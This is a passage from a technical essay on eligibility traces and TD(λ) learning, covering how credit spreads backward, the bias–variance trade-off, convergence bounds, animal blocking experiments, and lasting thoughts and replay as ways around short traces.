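The guarantee doesn't account for random variation. The small, distant shares of credit, which a cautious designer would most like to remove, help the learner handle it. Daley and colleagues tested this on a row of 19 states in which the learner moves left or right at random until it leaves at one end. They compared three settings with about the same contraction modulus: a lambda of 0.9 with no cut-off, 0.93 cut off at 20 steps, and 0.99 cut off at 10. Over ten episodes, averaged across 400 trials, the three performed almost identically at small learning rates. At larger ones, both versions with a cut-off made worse predictions than the one without.

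A designer might also want to skip the state closest to the reward, for example to keep credit away from the smile. Daley and colleagues show that this can fail badly. They changed TD(0) so that each state learns from the error one step later than usual, and tested it in a world with two states and no reward, so the correct value of both states is 0. At each step, the learner stays in its current state with probability 0.4 and switches to the other with probability 0.6.

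Suppose the first state's value is too high and the second's is too low. The second state usually leads to the first, which produces a positive error. The delayed rule assigns this error to the state before the second, which was usually the first, and so raises a value that is already too high. With gamma at 0.9 and alpha at 1, each average update increases the difference between the values by 21%. The values diverge unless they start equal.

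The general convergence result covers ordinary traces. A learner with a table of values converges on accurate values if its learning rate shrinks in a suitable way and the share of credit, apart from the discount, never increases with distance from the error. Rules that break this condition on credit may still converge, but the result doesn't guarantee it.

### Why engineers rarely choose lambda to limit credit

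Engineers usually choose lambda to make predictions accurate as quickly as possible. A low lambda produces bias because updates depend more on stored estimates, which may be wrong, while a high lambda produces variance because updates depend more on what happens later in the episode, including luck.

Sutton illustrates the problem with a board game in which a player knows from long experience that a certain position leads to a loss 90% of the time. In one game, the player reaches a new position that leads to this bad one, but wins anyway. A Monte Carlo learner treats the new position as a winning one. A one-step learner moves the new position's value toward a 10% chance of winning, which is probably more accurate because the lucky ending had nothing to do with that position. Sutton adds that the one-step learner would be misled if the bad position always led to victory when reached from the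 new one, because its description of the bad position would then leave out something important about how the game got there.

Daley and colleagues give an upper bound on the variance of the lambda-return that is proportional to 1 / (1 − γλ)², which roughly indicates how variance grows with lambda. At a gamma of 0.99, the bound is 84 times as high for a lambda of 0.9 as for a lambda of 0, and 10,000 times as high for a lambda of 1. The bound is loose, so the actual differences may be much smaller.

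Sutton's 1988 experiment measured the combined effect of bias and variance. He used a row of five states with an exit at each end. Each walk began in the middle state and moved left or right with equal probability. The learner predicted the chance of leaving on the right, which ranges from 1/6 to 5/6 across the five states. He tested seven values of lambda on 100 training sets of ten walks each.

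When Sutton presented each training set repeatedly until the predictions stopped changing, a lambda of 0 gave the smallest average error and a lambda of 1 gave the largest. The Monte Carlo answer (lambda of 1) fits the ten observed walks best, but it also fits their random variation. One-step learning (lambda of 0) converges on the predictions that follow from the most likely model of how the walk moves from state to state. When he presented each set only once, the best lambda was about 0.3, and 1 was again the worst. A lambda of 0 did worse than 0.3 because it passes information back slowly. Sutton noted that a learner could avoid this by storing a walk and updating its states in reverse order.

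The best setting therefore depends on how much experience the learner gets, as well as on the task. Intermediate values of lambda also do best in the 19-state version in *Eligibility Traces*, which measures error over the first ten episodes. Elelimy, Daley and colleagues (2025) point out in *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Gradient Eligibility Traces* that with a table of values, lambda affects only how quickly the learner reaches the correct answer. If a network can't represent the correct values exactly, lambda also affects which approximation it settles on.

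### Traces in recent deep learning

For years, most researchers believed eligibility traces did not work with neural networks. Many learners instead stored past experience in a buffer and trained on random samples from it. Work on streaming learners, which use each experience once and discard it, has revived interest in traces.

Elsayed and colleagues found that a plain actor-critic learner with traces diverged on 35 of 50 simulated control tasks, even with the best of 30 settings chosen for each. They then standardized the inputs and rewards, stabilized the network's internal signals and limited the size of each update. With these additions and lambda fixed at 0.8, one of their learners had a median score of 0.975 across 58 Atari games, where 0 is random play and 1 is the best average result of any method in the comparison. A learner with a buffer of a million experiences scored 0.662, and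 a plain one-step streaming learner scored 0.148. The one-step learner also lacked the other additions, so its lower score can't be attributed only to the missing trace.

Other recent systems use similar settings. Elelimy and colleagues tried lambdas of 0.7, 0.8, 0.9 and 0.95. They chose 0.8 for a streaming learner on MinAtar, a set of five simplified Atari games, and 0.95 for a buffered learner on simulated robots. A lambda of 0.95 is also the usual default for PPO, a popular method that developers have also used to train language models. With PPO's usual gamma of 0.99, this lambda gives a 1% reach of 76 steps.

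Elelimy and White used their new optimizer and a lambda of 0.8 in two streaming learners, which they compared with PPO on seven simulated robot tasks, with 30 runs of each. The streaming learners matched or beat PPO on most tasks but did worse on a two-legged walking task. On MinAtar, their learners outperformed an earlier streaming method in all five games. Compared with DQN, a standard learner with a buffer, they did better in one game, about equally well in two and worse in two. *Intentional Updates for Streaming Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also combines traces with controlled updates, but chooses how much to change each prediction instead of each weight. Its method often performs about as well as learners with buffers.

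In some networks, even the one-step update depends on earlier events. *Streaming Reinforcement Learning under Partial Observability with Real-Time Recurrent Learning* (2026) combines a trace with a recurrent network, which carries a memory from one step to the next. The network's gradient includes the effect of earlier observations on the current memory, even without the trace. In a test that required increasingly long memories, this combination still assigned credit successfully after simpler streaming methods had failed.

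Elsayed and colleagues provide the most direct evidence of how much performance is lost by setting lambda to 0. They removed the trace from their learners, left everything else unchanged, and tested them on five Atari games and five simulated robot tasks, with 30 runs of each version. Among the Atari games, removing the trace severely reduced performance in *Frostbite* but made little difference in *Enduro*.

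## How value spreads over repeated trials, even with one-step updates

In the water errand, one-step updates brought value to the kitchen on the second trip and would bring it to the request on the third. When the steps of a task are always the same, a designer can calculate exactly how fast value spreads backward.

### One step further back on each trial

Consider a chain of states that ends in a reward of 1 and that the learner always passes through in the same order. Number the states by their distance from the reward, so that state 1 is the last one and state 10 is ten steps back. Each state has its own stored value, which starts at zero. Gamma is 1, so the accurate value of every state is 1. (A lower gamma would reduce the final values of distant states, but not the time they take to get there.)

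Let Vₖ(n) be the value of state k after n trials. On the next trial, the learner moves from state k to state k − 1 without receiving a reward, and the one-step update gives

Vₖ(n+1) = (1 − α)Vₖ(n) + αVₖ₋₁(n)

For state 1, the reward takes the place of the next state's value, so V₀ is always 1. The learner reaches state k before state k − 1, so it can update state k only from the value that state k − 1 had at the end of the previous trial.

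The same equation describes repeated tries at something that succeeds with probability α. There are two ways to have at least k successes after n + 1 tries. Either the last try fails, with probability 1 − α, and the first n tries already include k successes, or it succeeds, with probability α, and the first n tries need to include only k − 1. The starting values match too, so

Vₖ(n) = the probability of at least k successes in n tries

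Nothing about the learner is random here. The probability is just a convenient way to calculate its values.

A state k steps back therefore keeps a value of exactly zero until trial k, since k successes need at least k tries. In Sutton's words, the change "works back an additional step with each presentation". With α = 0.1, the state 10 steps back rises on the tenth trial to only 0.1¹⁰, or one ten-billionth. After n trials the average number of successes is αn, so the front, where values are about half their final size, is about αn steps back. It moves α steps per trial, or one step every ten trials here.

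With lambda at 1, every trial moves each state's value a tenth of the remaining distance toward 1, however far back the state is, so the value is 1 − 0.9ⁿ after n trials.

| Trials | Lambda 0, five steps back | Lambda 0, ten steps back | Lambda 0, twenty steps back | Lambda 1, any state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.04 | 0.000007 | almost 0 | 0.88 |
| 50 | 0.57 | 0.02 | almost 0 | 0.99 |
| 100 | 0.98 | 0.55 | 0.002 | 1.00 |
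| 200 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.53 | 1.00 |

After 100 trials, state 10 has over half of its eventual value, though a designer who looked only at that state after 20 trials might conclude that the one-step learner had kept value away from it. Value also falls gradually with distance. At 100 trials, it is 0.88 seven steps back, 0.55 ten steps back and 0.20 thirteen steps back.

### How lambda changes the speed

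The calculation extends to any lambda. With a trace, each success moves value back by a variable number of steps: one step with probability 1 − λ, two with probability (1 − λ)λ, and so on. These are the weights of the lambda-return. The average is 1/(1 − λ) steps, so the front moves at

α / (1 − λ) steps per trial

| Lambda | Speed of the front at alpha 0.1 | State 10 after 20 trials | State 10 after 100 trials |
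|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1 steps per trial | 0.000007 | 0.55 |
| 0.5 | 0.2 steps per trial | 0.07 | 0.94 |
| 0.9 | 1 step per trial | 0.64 | 1.00 |
| 1 | the whole chain at once | 0.88 | 1.00 |

Halving alpha slows the backward spread of value as much as reducing lambda from 0.5 to 0. A designer who lowers lambda and then raises alpha to make up for slow learning may undo most of the delay.

*RUDDER* (2018), which proposes a way to move delayed rewards closer to the actions that earned them, proves that the first update to a distant state is a power of alpha, as above. It concludes that the number of updates TD needs grows exponentially with the delay. That doesn't follow for the fixed chain, where the value of state 10 rises from one ten-billionth at trial 10 to 0.55 at trial 100, and the number of trials needed is roughly proportional to the distance. *RUDDER* is mainly about learners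 whose path varies from trial to trial, but the small first update doesn't show how long they take either.

If alpha shrinks over trials, the number of trials value needs to spread back can grow exponentially with the number of steps. Suppose alpha is 1/n on trial n, which makes each value a plain average of all its past update targets. The chance of success on trial n is now 1/n, so the average number of successes grows only as the logarithm of n, and each further step back multiplies the number of trials needed by about 2.7. State 10 reaches half its final value after roughly 9,000 trials and state 20 after roughly 190 million, compared with about 100 and 200 trials at a constant alpha of 0.1.

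In practice, that schedule would limit the spread of value far more than lambda 0 does with a constant alpha. It works only with a short trace, because with lambda at 1 and alpha at 1 on the first trial, every state in the chain would get its full value immediately. It also requires the learner to repeat the same behavior many times. If each state keeps its own visit count, alpha starts at 1 again for every new state.

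### Stopping after a set number of trials

A designer could use the delay to limit how far credit spreads by freezing all values after N trials. With one-step updates on a chain like this, no state more than N steps back would have gained any value. The practical limit is tighter, since with alpha at 0.1, state 10 has a value of only 0.005 after 40 trials.

Stopping after 40 trials also leaves the closer states undervalued. The value is 0.99 one step back, 0.78 three steps back and 0.37 five steps back, although the accurate value is 1 for all of them. If checking the figures in a budget is five steps before the person's reaction, the machine will undervalue it. The designer would have to wait until trial 52 for the value three steps back to reach 0.9, and by then the value ten steps back is 0.03.

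A higher alpha makes a sharper boundary between the states that credit has reached and those it has not. With alpha at 1, five trials give the last five states their full value and leave the sixth from the end at zero. But each update then completely replaces the old estimate, so one unlucky outcome would erase everything learned about the last state. *RUDDER* dismisses an alpha of 1 for this reason.

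Counting trials is also harder outside a single fixed chain, because value spreads from any state that already has it. Suppose the office machine has done so many budgets that showing a result has a value close to 1. The first time it translates a letter and shows the result, the step just before that gains 0.1 in value, even though no translation has ever earned a reward. A limit of 40 trials per task would therefore let value spread much further from the original reward than it could in 40 trials. The designer would have to count trials over the machine's whole life and then stop it from learning new tasks in the same way.

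One-step updates can even give value to a state that no reward has ever followed. Suppose half the errands that pass through the mail room end in a reward, so its value is 0.5. The machine then enters it from the loading dock for the first time, and the errand fails. A Monte Carlo learner leaves the dock's value at zero because no reward followed, but a one-step learner computes an error of 0.5 on entering the mail room and, with a step size of 0.1, raises the dock's value to 0.05.

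*The Paths Perspective on Value Learning* (Greydanus and Olah, 2019) explains why this usually helps statistically. Where two paths cross, the learner could have arrived by one and left by the other. Monte Carlo averages only over the paths the learner took, while TD learning in effect averages over every path that can be made by joining pieces of them. Averaging over more paths tends to make its estimates vary less. But lowering lambda has two opposite effects for a designer worried about stray value. Each update changes fewer states, but a reward can eventually give value to states on other paths as well as the one that led to it.

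### Where the values end up

The chain always reaches the same final values, whatever lambda is. Sutton proved the first of several much more general versions of this result in a 1988 paper, where he noted that nobody had yet shown any TD method to be stable. He showed that the predictions of TD(0) converge on average to the accurate ones in tasks that always end and in which the next state depends only on the current one, provided that alpha is small enough and the learner updates its weights between episodes.

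Tsitsiklis and Van Roy, in *Analysis of Temporal-Difference Learning with Function Approximation*, extended the result to every lambda from 0 to 1 and to a learner that updates continually during a single endless stream of experience. Its weights converge with probability 1, and not only on average. The proof has three main conditions:

- The learner keeps returning to every state.
- No feature is just a weighted sum of the others.
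- The learning rates never increase. Added together they grow without limit, but the sum of their squares is finite.

An alpha of 1/n meets the last condition. The rates have an infinite sum, so the updates can correct any starting value, and their squares have a finite sum, so random variation fades. Daley and colleagues require the same two conditions in their convergence result for the tabular case.

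If some choice of weights gives every state its accurate value, the learner converges on those weights at any lambda. A table with a separate entry for each state always allows this. Lambda then has no effect on how far value eventually spreads, and each state leading to the reward ends up with the correct value for its position.

With a constant alpha, the values never settle completely if the reward varies. *RUDDER* gives the remaining variance of a running average as α/(2 − α) times the variance of the outcomes. If a reward of 1 follows the last state half the time and alpha is 0.1, the state's value fluctuates around 0.5, typically differing from it by about 0.11.

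### When states share features

When situations share features, as they would in a brain-like learner, there may be no choice of weights that makes every value accurate. Lambda then affects the final result, and Tsitsiklis and Van Roy proved an upper limit on how bad that result can be:

final error ≤ (1 − λγ)/(1 − γ) × smallest possible error

The table shows how many times larger the final error can be than the smallest possible error, which is the error left by the best weights available. Both errors count a state more heavily if the learner visits it more often.

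| Lambda | Gamma 0.9 | Gamma 0.99 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 100 |
| 0.5 | 5.5 | 50.5 |
| 0.9 | 1.9 | 10.9 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |

Suppose the best weights leave an error of 0.01 and gamma is 0.99. A learner with lambda at 1 will find those weights. With lambda at 0, the upper limit on the error is 1, so the learner might do almost as well or much worse. Tsitsiklis and Van Roy nevertheless think the formula strongly suggests that a higher lambda will give more accurate final values. They add that in many experiments, learning was faster with lambda below 1.

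*A Counterexample to Temporal Differences Learning* (Bertsekas, 1995) shows that the damage can be severe. One of its examples is the chain above with 50 states, no discounting and a single feature, the distance from the end. The learner has one weight, w, and estimates the value of state k as k × w. The true value is 1 everywhere, so no weight fits well.

On each move from state k to state k − 1, the error is r + (k − 1)w − kw, or r − w, where r is the reward for that move. The one-step update multiplies this error by the feature, k. The reward of 1 arrives on leaving state 1, where the feature is smallest, so it raises the weight by only α, while the −w terms lower it by αw × (1 + 2 + … + 50) over the trial. The weight stops changing when these amounts are equal, at w = 1/1275, or about 0.0008.

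With lambda at 0, the values therefore run from 0.0008 just before the reward to 0.04 at the start of the chain. With lambda at 1, the weight is about 0.03 and the values run from 0.03 to 1.5, the best fit this feature allows. More trials wouldn't change either result. The one-step learner has failed to value any state. Distant states have almost no value, as the designer wanted, but the state right before the reward has even less.

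In Bertsekas's other example, the first move out of state 50 gives a reward of −49 and each later move gives a reward of 1. Bertsekas works with costs, but the arithmetic is the same for rewards. The accurate value of state 49 is 49. A lambda of 1 gives it a value of 46, and a lambda of 0 gives it −47, so the one-step learner would avoid the most valuable state in the chain. Bertsekas chose these numbers to make the problem as clear as possible, and he mentions a backgammon program that played better when its developer trained it with a small lambda. He proposes a modified one-step update that subtracts the next state's gradient. In the first example, this update gives the start of the chain its accurate value of 1, though the overall fit is still worse than with a lambda of 1.

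If one feature is always active, value can't disappear in this way. *Fast and Robust Convergence Rate for TD(0) with Linear Function Approximation* (2026) proves that the average of TD(0)'s final values, weighted by how often the learner visits each state, then equals the correct average, which is the average reward per step divided by 1 − γ. With an average reward of 0.01 and γ = 0.99, it is 1. If poor features cause the learner to undervalue some states, it must overvalue others, so a designer who changes the features to remove value from one precursor should check which other states gained value.

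Features can also carry value between states that have little to do with each other. Greydanus and Olah describe a learner that assumes nearby places have similar values, in a world divided by a long wall. Value spreads across the wall, even though getting around it takes many steps. Every method makes this mistake, but TD learning amplifies it because each wrong estimate becomes a target for others. A neural network makes similar mistakes early on and can learn to correct them. Greydanus and Olah suggest that starting training with a high lambda and lowering it later, once the network has a good description of the world, might help. A designer hoping to keep early coincidences from gaining credit would want to start with a low lambda and raise it later.

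The guarantees are weaker for neural networks than for weighted sums. For weighted sums, *Convergence of TD(0) under Polynomial Mixing with Nonlinear Function Approximation* (2025) derives bounds on TD(0)'s error that shrink during training, even if the influence of earlier states fades slowly. Tsitsiklis and Van Roy describe a nonlinear learner whose values grow without limit under TD(0), but they call it somewhat contrived and leave open whether ordinary neural networks could do the same. They also found that TD(0) can diverge with a weighted sum if the learner doesn't update states in proportion to how often it naturally visits them.

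### Coincidences

A long trace gives credit to coincidental events as soon as a reward arrives. With alpha at 0.1 and lambda at 1, a siren that happens to sound at any point before the first reward gains a weight of 0.1.

The siren can lose this credit if it sounds again. Its weight falls by a tenth each time it sounds, nothing else predicts a reward, and no reward follows. It loses about half the credit after seven such times, 90% after 22 and 99% after 44.

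Lambda also affects how fast credit disappears. Suppose the machine once took an unusual route of ten states to a reward, and a lambda of 1 gave each state a value of 0.1. The next time, the route ends without a reward. If lambda is still 1, all ten values fall to 0.09. If the designer has since set lambda to 0, only the last value falls, because each of the other states leads to a state with the same value and so produces no error.

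With a low lambda, losses move back through the states as slowly as gains. If a fully learned chain stops producing rewards, a one-step learner with an alpha of 0.1 keeps almost all of the value of state 10 for the first 20 trials and still has 45% of it after 100. With lambda at 1, only 12% is left after 20 trials.

A siren on the first rewarded trial is also the most favorable case for a short trace. Suppose instead that it sounds once, ten steps before the reward, on some later trial. On that trial, the siren's weight rises as much as the value of state 10, because the two are active together and share the same errors. The value of state 10 starts at 0 and ends at 1 at any lambda, so its rises over training always add up to 1. Lambda therefore changes when a coincidence can gain credit, but not the total credit available.

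With lambda at 1, a siren on the first trial gains 0.1 in value, and later ones gain steadily less. With lambda at 0, a siren gains almost nothing during the first few dozen trials, then up to about 0.014 around trial 90, as the front passes. For a siren on a random trial among the first 200, the average gain is 0.005 in both cases. The one-step learner makes many small mistakes instead of a few large ones. This is still an improvement if only large values affect what the machine does, and a clear improvement if training stops before the front arrives.

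### Rewards that something already predicts

By the end of training, no prediction errors are left, so events that merely coincide with the outcome gain no value. In a similar effect that psychologists call blocking, an animal that has learned that one signal predicts an outcome learns little about a second signal presented along with it.

Suppose the budget machine has its first 20 successes with the desk lamp off. With alpha at 0.1, the weight of "person satisfied" reaches 0.88. If the lamp is then on for every later success, the two features share the remaining 0.12 equally, so the lamp's weight ends at 0.06 instead of the 0.5 it reaches when the lamp is on from the beginning.

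Byrnes calls this property of credit assignment "finders keepers." A designer could use it by making sure the machine learns the intended concept early. But whichever concept the machine learns first has the advantage. If the machine learned to rely on the lamp first, satisfaction would gain no credit until the lamp's predictions began to fail. Byrnes adds that a better predictor can still displace the first one.

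Blocking is much weaker when the added cue starts before the trained one. Suppose a tone, B, already predicts a reward perfectly and has a weight of 1. A light, A, is then added that comes on one step before the tone and stays on until the reward. When the tone begins, the predicted reward jumps from 0 to 1. This produces an error of 1 even though no reward has arrived yet, and with alpha at 0.1 the light gains 0.1. The two weights now add up to 1.1, so the reward is 0.1 less than predicted when it arrives, and both weights lose 0.01.

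On every later trial, the light's weight rises at the start of the tone, and both weights fall at the reward. After 20 trials, the light has a weight of 0.82 and the tone has fallen to 0.38. After 50, the tone has only 0.04. Nearly all the credit has moved from the tone to the light, the earlier signal, even though the learner used one-step updates with no eligibility trace.

Kehoe, Schreurs and Graham (1987), in *Temporal primacy overrides prior training in serial compound conditioning*, tested a similar prediction on 32 rabbits. The prediction came from Sutton and Barto's 1981 model, a forerunner of TD learning. The outcome was a brief electric shock near the eye instead of a reward, and the rabbits learned to close their third eyelid when they expected it. Half of them first spent four days learning that a half-second signal came just before the shock. Then, for 12 days, all the rabbits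 received both this signal and an earlier one that began two seconds before the shock. The earlier signal stayed on until the shock for some rabbits and lasted half a second for others.

When the earlier signal stayed on, blocking was slight. On days 3 to 8, the pretrained rabbits responded to the earlier signal only about 8 percentage points less often than rabbits without pretraining. Their responses to the original signal, presented alone, fell from about 77% of tests to about 53%. When the earlier signal was short, blocking was stronger. The pretrained rabbits' response rate to the earlier signal never exceeded 20%, compared with a peak of 42% in rabbits without pretraining. Their responses to the original signal still fell, from 81% to about 40%.

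When the signals overlapped, the fall agrees with the model, though it was far from complete. The model didn't predict any fall for the short signal. Kehoe and colleagues suggest that some internal representation of the short signal outlasted it. They also acknowledge that the experiment lacked a group that continued with only the original signal, which would have shown more clearly that the earlier signal caused the fall. Sutton and Barto later revised their model into one based on TD learning, and in simulations it reproduced both blocking and the spread of learning from a later signal to an earlier one.

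## Long-lasting thoughts, replay and planning as routes around a short trace

The light in the rabbit-style example took over the tone's credit because it came on early and stayed on until the reward. A thought can also start early and last until the reward. Someone who decides to get lunch may have that intention in mind on the bus, in line and at the first bite. The intention's weight is part of the value of each of those moments, so one update at the first bite also changes the value of the bus ride.

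### One thought at two moments

Byrnes uses this point to answer an old objection to TD learning as a theory of the brain. In a chain of separate states, value moves back at most one step per trial. If a step lasts 0.3 seconds, a month contains roughly 10 million steps, so a person would need about 10 million vacations before learning to plan one a month ahead. In a version revised in 2026, Byrnes argues that the brain's description of its situation includes concepts that last. The thought "I'm getting lunch" is active ten minutes before the meal and still active when the person bites into the sandwich, so the brain can learn from as little as one meal that the thought predicts food.

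He gives the example of being downstairs, feeling cold and thinking of a cozy sweater. Climbing the stairs to get it takes 30 seconds, or 100 time steps of 0.3 seconds each. During the climb, the Steering Subsystem has no independent evidence that anything good is happening, so it uses the Thought Assessors' favorable prediction, and he keeps climbing. The sweater's warmth and softness then provide the real signal once he puts it on. Because the idea of the sweater was active throughout, this signal raises the value of the whole climb.

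Some readers couldn't see how a predictor that looks only 0.3 seconds ahead could manage this. One suggested that the prediction must move earlier with each repetition, first by 0.3 seconds, then by 0.6, then by 0.9. Byrnes replied that this happens in AI systems and may happen in animals, but that he thinks it is rare. He asked the reader to imagine a predictor that receives the same input, c, for five minutes, until a signal shows that its output was too low. The learning rule then raises F(c), the output for that input. Because the input was also c four minutes earlier, the output at that point will be higher next time too. Real situations don't stay the same for five minutes, but parts of them do, and he thinks that is enough.

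### Two trials with an intention

Suppose an errand has ten steps and ends in a reward of 1. The intention to help is active at every step, and each step also has a feature of its own that is active only then. The value of the state k steps back is

V(k) = p + sₖ

where p is the weight of the intention and sₖ is the weight of that step's own feature. All weights start at zero. Alpha is 0.1, lambda is 0 and gamma is 1.

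On the first trial, the only error occurs at the reward and equals 1. It raises both p and the last step's own weight to 0.1. The last step now has a value of 0.2, and the other nine each have a value of 0.1.

On the second trial the first eight moves are between states of equal value, so they produce no error. The move into the last step produces an error of 0.2 − 0.1 = 0.1, which raises p to 0.11. The last step is now worth 0.21, so the error at the reward is 0.79, and p rises to 0.189.

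| Trials | Separate states, one step back | Separate states, ten steps back | With the intention, one step back | With the intention, ten steps back |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 | 0 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| 2 | 0.19 | 0 | 0.37 | 0.19 |
| 20 | 0.88 | 0.000007 | 1.11 | 0.85 |

After 20 trials, the value ten steps back is 0.85. A lambda of 1 would have given it 0.88 in the chain of separate states, so the intention does nearly all the work of a full trace. (The 1.11 is a temporary overshoot.)

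Value also spreads to whatever came before the intention. On the second trial, forming the intention raises the predicted reward from 0 to 0.1, and the one-step update passes a tenth of that increase to the thought just before it, such as reading the request. In a chain of separate states, a state eleven steps before the reward would gain no value until the eleventh trial. With lasting thoughts, the delay depends more on how often the learner's intention changes than on how many steps pass.

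A designer would like the final weights less. Every error that changes a step's own weight changes p by the same amount, so p always equals the sum of the other ten weights. When learning is complete, every state has a value of 1, so p must be 10/11, or 0.91, and each of the other weights must be 0.09. By the same arithmetic, if the desk lamp is on throughout every errand and is the only feature that lasts, it ends with a weight of 0.91, while "person satisfied", active only in the last step, ends with 0.09. If the intention lasts as long as the lamp, each of them ends with 0.48 and "person satisfied" with 0.05. As before, varied experience can correct this.

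Lasting features also speed up unlearning. If the rewards stop, the value ten steps back falls from 1 to 0.15 in 20 trials, whereas a one-step learner with separate states would keep almost all of it. Byrnes gives a possible human example, the therapist David Burns, who was afraid of heights in high school. A teacher had him stand at the top of a ladder until the fear passed. He was terrified for about 15 minutes, then suddenly calm, and he enjoyed working at heights from then on. Byrnes suggests that an innate circuit eventually overrode the alarm. Because the situation on the ladder hadn't changed, that one correction applied to every moment of it. The story fits the model, but it is one man's recollection, and other theories of fear could also explain it.

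### How discounting limits a lasting thought

Byrnes leaves discounting out of his circuit for simplicity, and the vacation example depends on this. In an ordinary TD learner with gamma below 1, a lasting thought loses a little value at every step without a reward, because the next state's value counts for slightly less than the present one's. If the thought is the only feature and lasts n steps, the losses balance the gain from a final reward of 1 when its weight is about

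1 / (1 + (n − 1)(1 − γ))

With gamma at 0.99, a thought that lasts 10 steps has a final weight of 0.92, compared with 0.50 for 100 steps and about 0.00001 for 10 million. A textbook learner with this gamma would therefore not be motivated by a vacation a month away, however well it remembered the plan. Even when lambda is 0, gamma limits the value of long-lasting thoughts, including good long-term intentions, just as it limits the value of lamps.

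### Why models of dopamine often show slow spread

Many TD models of the brain contain no lasting features. Mondragón, Gray and colleagues (2014), in *SSCC TD*, explain that the standard description of a stimulus divides it into components, each active for only one time step. A ten-second tone becomes a series of brief, unrelated events, again a chain of separate states. Value therefore moves backward slowly in these models partly because of how the modelers describe the tone.

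Mondragón and colleagues also describe how value passes between stimuli that share elements. Pavlov gave a dog food after a luminous circle but not after a luminous square. The features shared by the two shapes gain value from the circle, so at first the square also makes the dog expect food. Thoughts can share elements in the same way. The intention to help with a letter and the intention to help with a budget both include "helping", so when the machine first helps with a letter, that intention can already have value gained from budgets.

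### Long traces give long-lasting features extra credit

If a feature has been active for k steps when the reward arrives, its accumulating trace is

(1 − (γλ)ᵏ) / (1 − γλ)

With a gamma of 0.99 and a lambda of 0.9, γλ is 0.891, and the trace of a feature active on every step is 4.0 after 5 steps, 6.3 after 10 and 9.2 after 100, as with the desk lamp earlier. If lambda is 1 instead, the trace reaches 63 after 100 steps. A feature active only on the last step has a trace of 1 in every case.

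The next table shows how much weight three features gain from a first reward of 1, with alpha at 0.1.

| Feature | Lambda 0 | Lambda 0.9, accumulating trace | Lambda 0.9, replacing trace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intention, active for the last 100 steps | 0.10 | 0.92 | 0.10 |
| Satisfaction, active only in the last step | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Siren, active only in the fifth step before the reward | 0 | 0.06 | 0.06 |

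An accumulating trace can also push a value past the correct answer, as in the example of the long wait in the kitchen. Van Seijen and colleagues show that a learner that follows the forward view exactly avoids this. With lambda at 1 and no discounting, if the learner stays in one state for T steps and then receives a reward of 1, the value moves a fraction 1 − (1 − α)ᵀ of the way to the correct answer, so it can't overshoot as long as alpha is at most 1.

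Replacing traces remove the extra credit because they reset to 1 at every step while the feature is active. Van Seijen and colleagues point out that if a learner's only feature is always active, a replacing trace makes it behave exactly like TD(0) at any lambda. They count this as a defect because the learner loses the benefits of looking several steps ahead. A designer worried about lamps gaining extra credit might count it as an advantage. But the siren is active for only one step, so its trace fades in the usual way and it gains as much credit as before.

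### Networks that learn to remember a cue

So far the lasting feature has come from outside the learning rule. Recurrent networks can learn to produce such features because they keep a memory of earlier steps.

*Online reinforcement learning of state representation in recurrent network* simulates a small patch of cortex with 5 to 40 units. A cue comes three half-second steps before a reward. The TD error changes both the connections within the network and the weights that turn its activity into a value. The model has no eligibility trace. Correcting the inner connections exactly would require the strengths of connections elsewhere in the brain, so the main version uses fixed random numbers instead.

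After 1,000 trials, the trained networks predicted reward more accurately, on average over 100 simulations, than networks in which only the output weights could learn. Random feedback worked about as well as exact feedback, and a version that kept activity, value weights and feedback from going below zero did better still. The networks also coped with an irrelevant cue that appeared at random on up to 30% of steps, although predictions became somewhat less accurate. The accuracy measure covered the values between the cue and the reward, so it doesn't show how much value the irrelevant cue gained.

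The delays lasted only three to six steps, and errors grew as the delays lengthened. The half-second steps also include some hidden memory, because they stand in for slow chemical changes at synapses. According to the study, its networks could be a coarse approximation of a more detailed method that does use traces. The results support the claim that TD learning can bridge a short gap without an explicit trace, but they do not show that the brain never needs one.

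An earlier model showed what such a network can learn with stronger training. Hennig, Romero Pinto and colleagues (2023), in *Emergence of belief-like representations through reinforcement learning*, trained networks of 50 units on two tasks that other researchers had given to mice. In both tasks an odor came 1.2 to 2.8 seconds before a drink, but in one of them the drink failed to come 10% of the time. When the drink was certain, the mice's dopamine response to it was smaller the later it came, presumably because they expected it more with each moment. When the drink might not come, a late one produced a larger response than an early one. The networks' prediction errors showed both patterns.

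Hennig and colleagues also tested whether the networks had learned to track how likely each hidden stage of the task was. A weighted sum of the units' activity explained 61% of the variation in these probabilities in the first task and 67% in the second, compared with 38% and 41% before training. But their training method, backpropagation through time, calculates how each connection affected the network's activity at many earlier steps. Credit from a single error can therefore spread far back, even though the learner has no eligibility trace in the sense of TD(λ).

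### Fast sweeps through past and future places

A trace that is short in seconds can also reach further if the brain runs through events faster than they happen. As a rat runs, cells in its hippocampus represent its location, but not steadily. Five to ten times a second, during a rhythm called theta, the location they represent sweeps from behind the animal to in front of it. George (2023), in *Theta sequences as eligibility traces*, proposes that these sweeps lengthen the effective trace:

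effective trace = actual trace × sweep speed / running speed

To test this, he simulated an animal running at 10 centimeters per second around a 2-meter track with a small reward at one point. The model had 200 place features and a trace lasting only 10 milliseconds. Sweeps at 1.25 meters per second should make that trace act like one lasting 0.125 seconds, and sweeps at 40 meters per second should make it act like one lasting 4 seconds. As expected, with slow sweeps value spread back from the reward over many laps, as in TD(0). With fast sweeps, value rose all around the track at once, as it does with a lambda of 1.

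Real sweeps cover about 2 to 10 meters per second, which corresponds to an effective trace of 0.2 to 1 second. George found that learning changed sharply from one pattern to the other within this range. One flaw in the method is that each sweep ends with a jump back to a place behind the animal, which the learner treats as a real movement. He suspects that this is why the slower sweeps never produced quite the right values. The simulation covers a single route at constant speed, so it shows that sweeps could extend a trace, not that rats use them this way. It also gives engineers another reason not to judge a trace's reach by its duration alone. If a machine rehearses events at 50 times their real speed, a trace of 10 milliseconds covers half a second of experience.

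### Replaying one success many times

Learners can also return to an experience after it is over. *Experience Replay Using Transition Sequences* (2017) describes a program that stores sequences of steps and replays them from last to first, applying an ordinary one-step update to each as if it had just happened. Because the later state changes first, some of its new value carries back immediately to the state before it.

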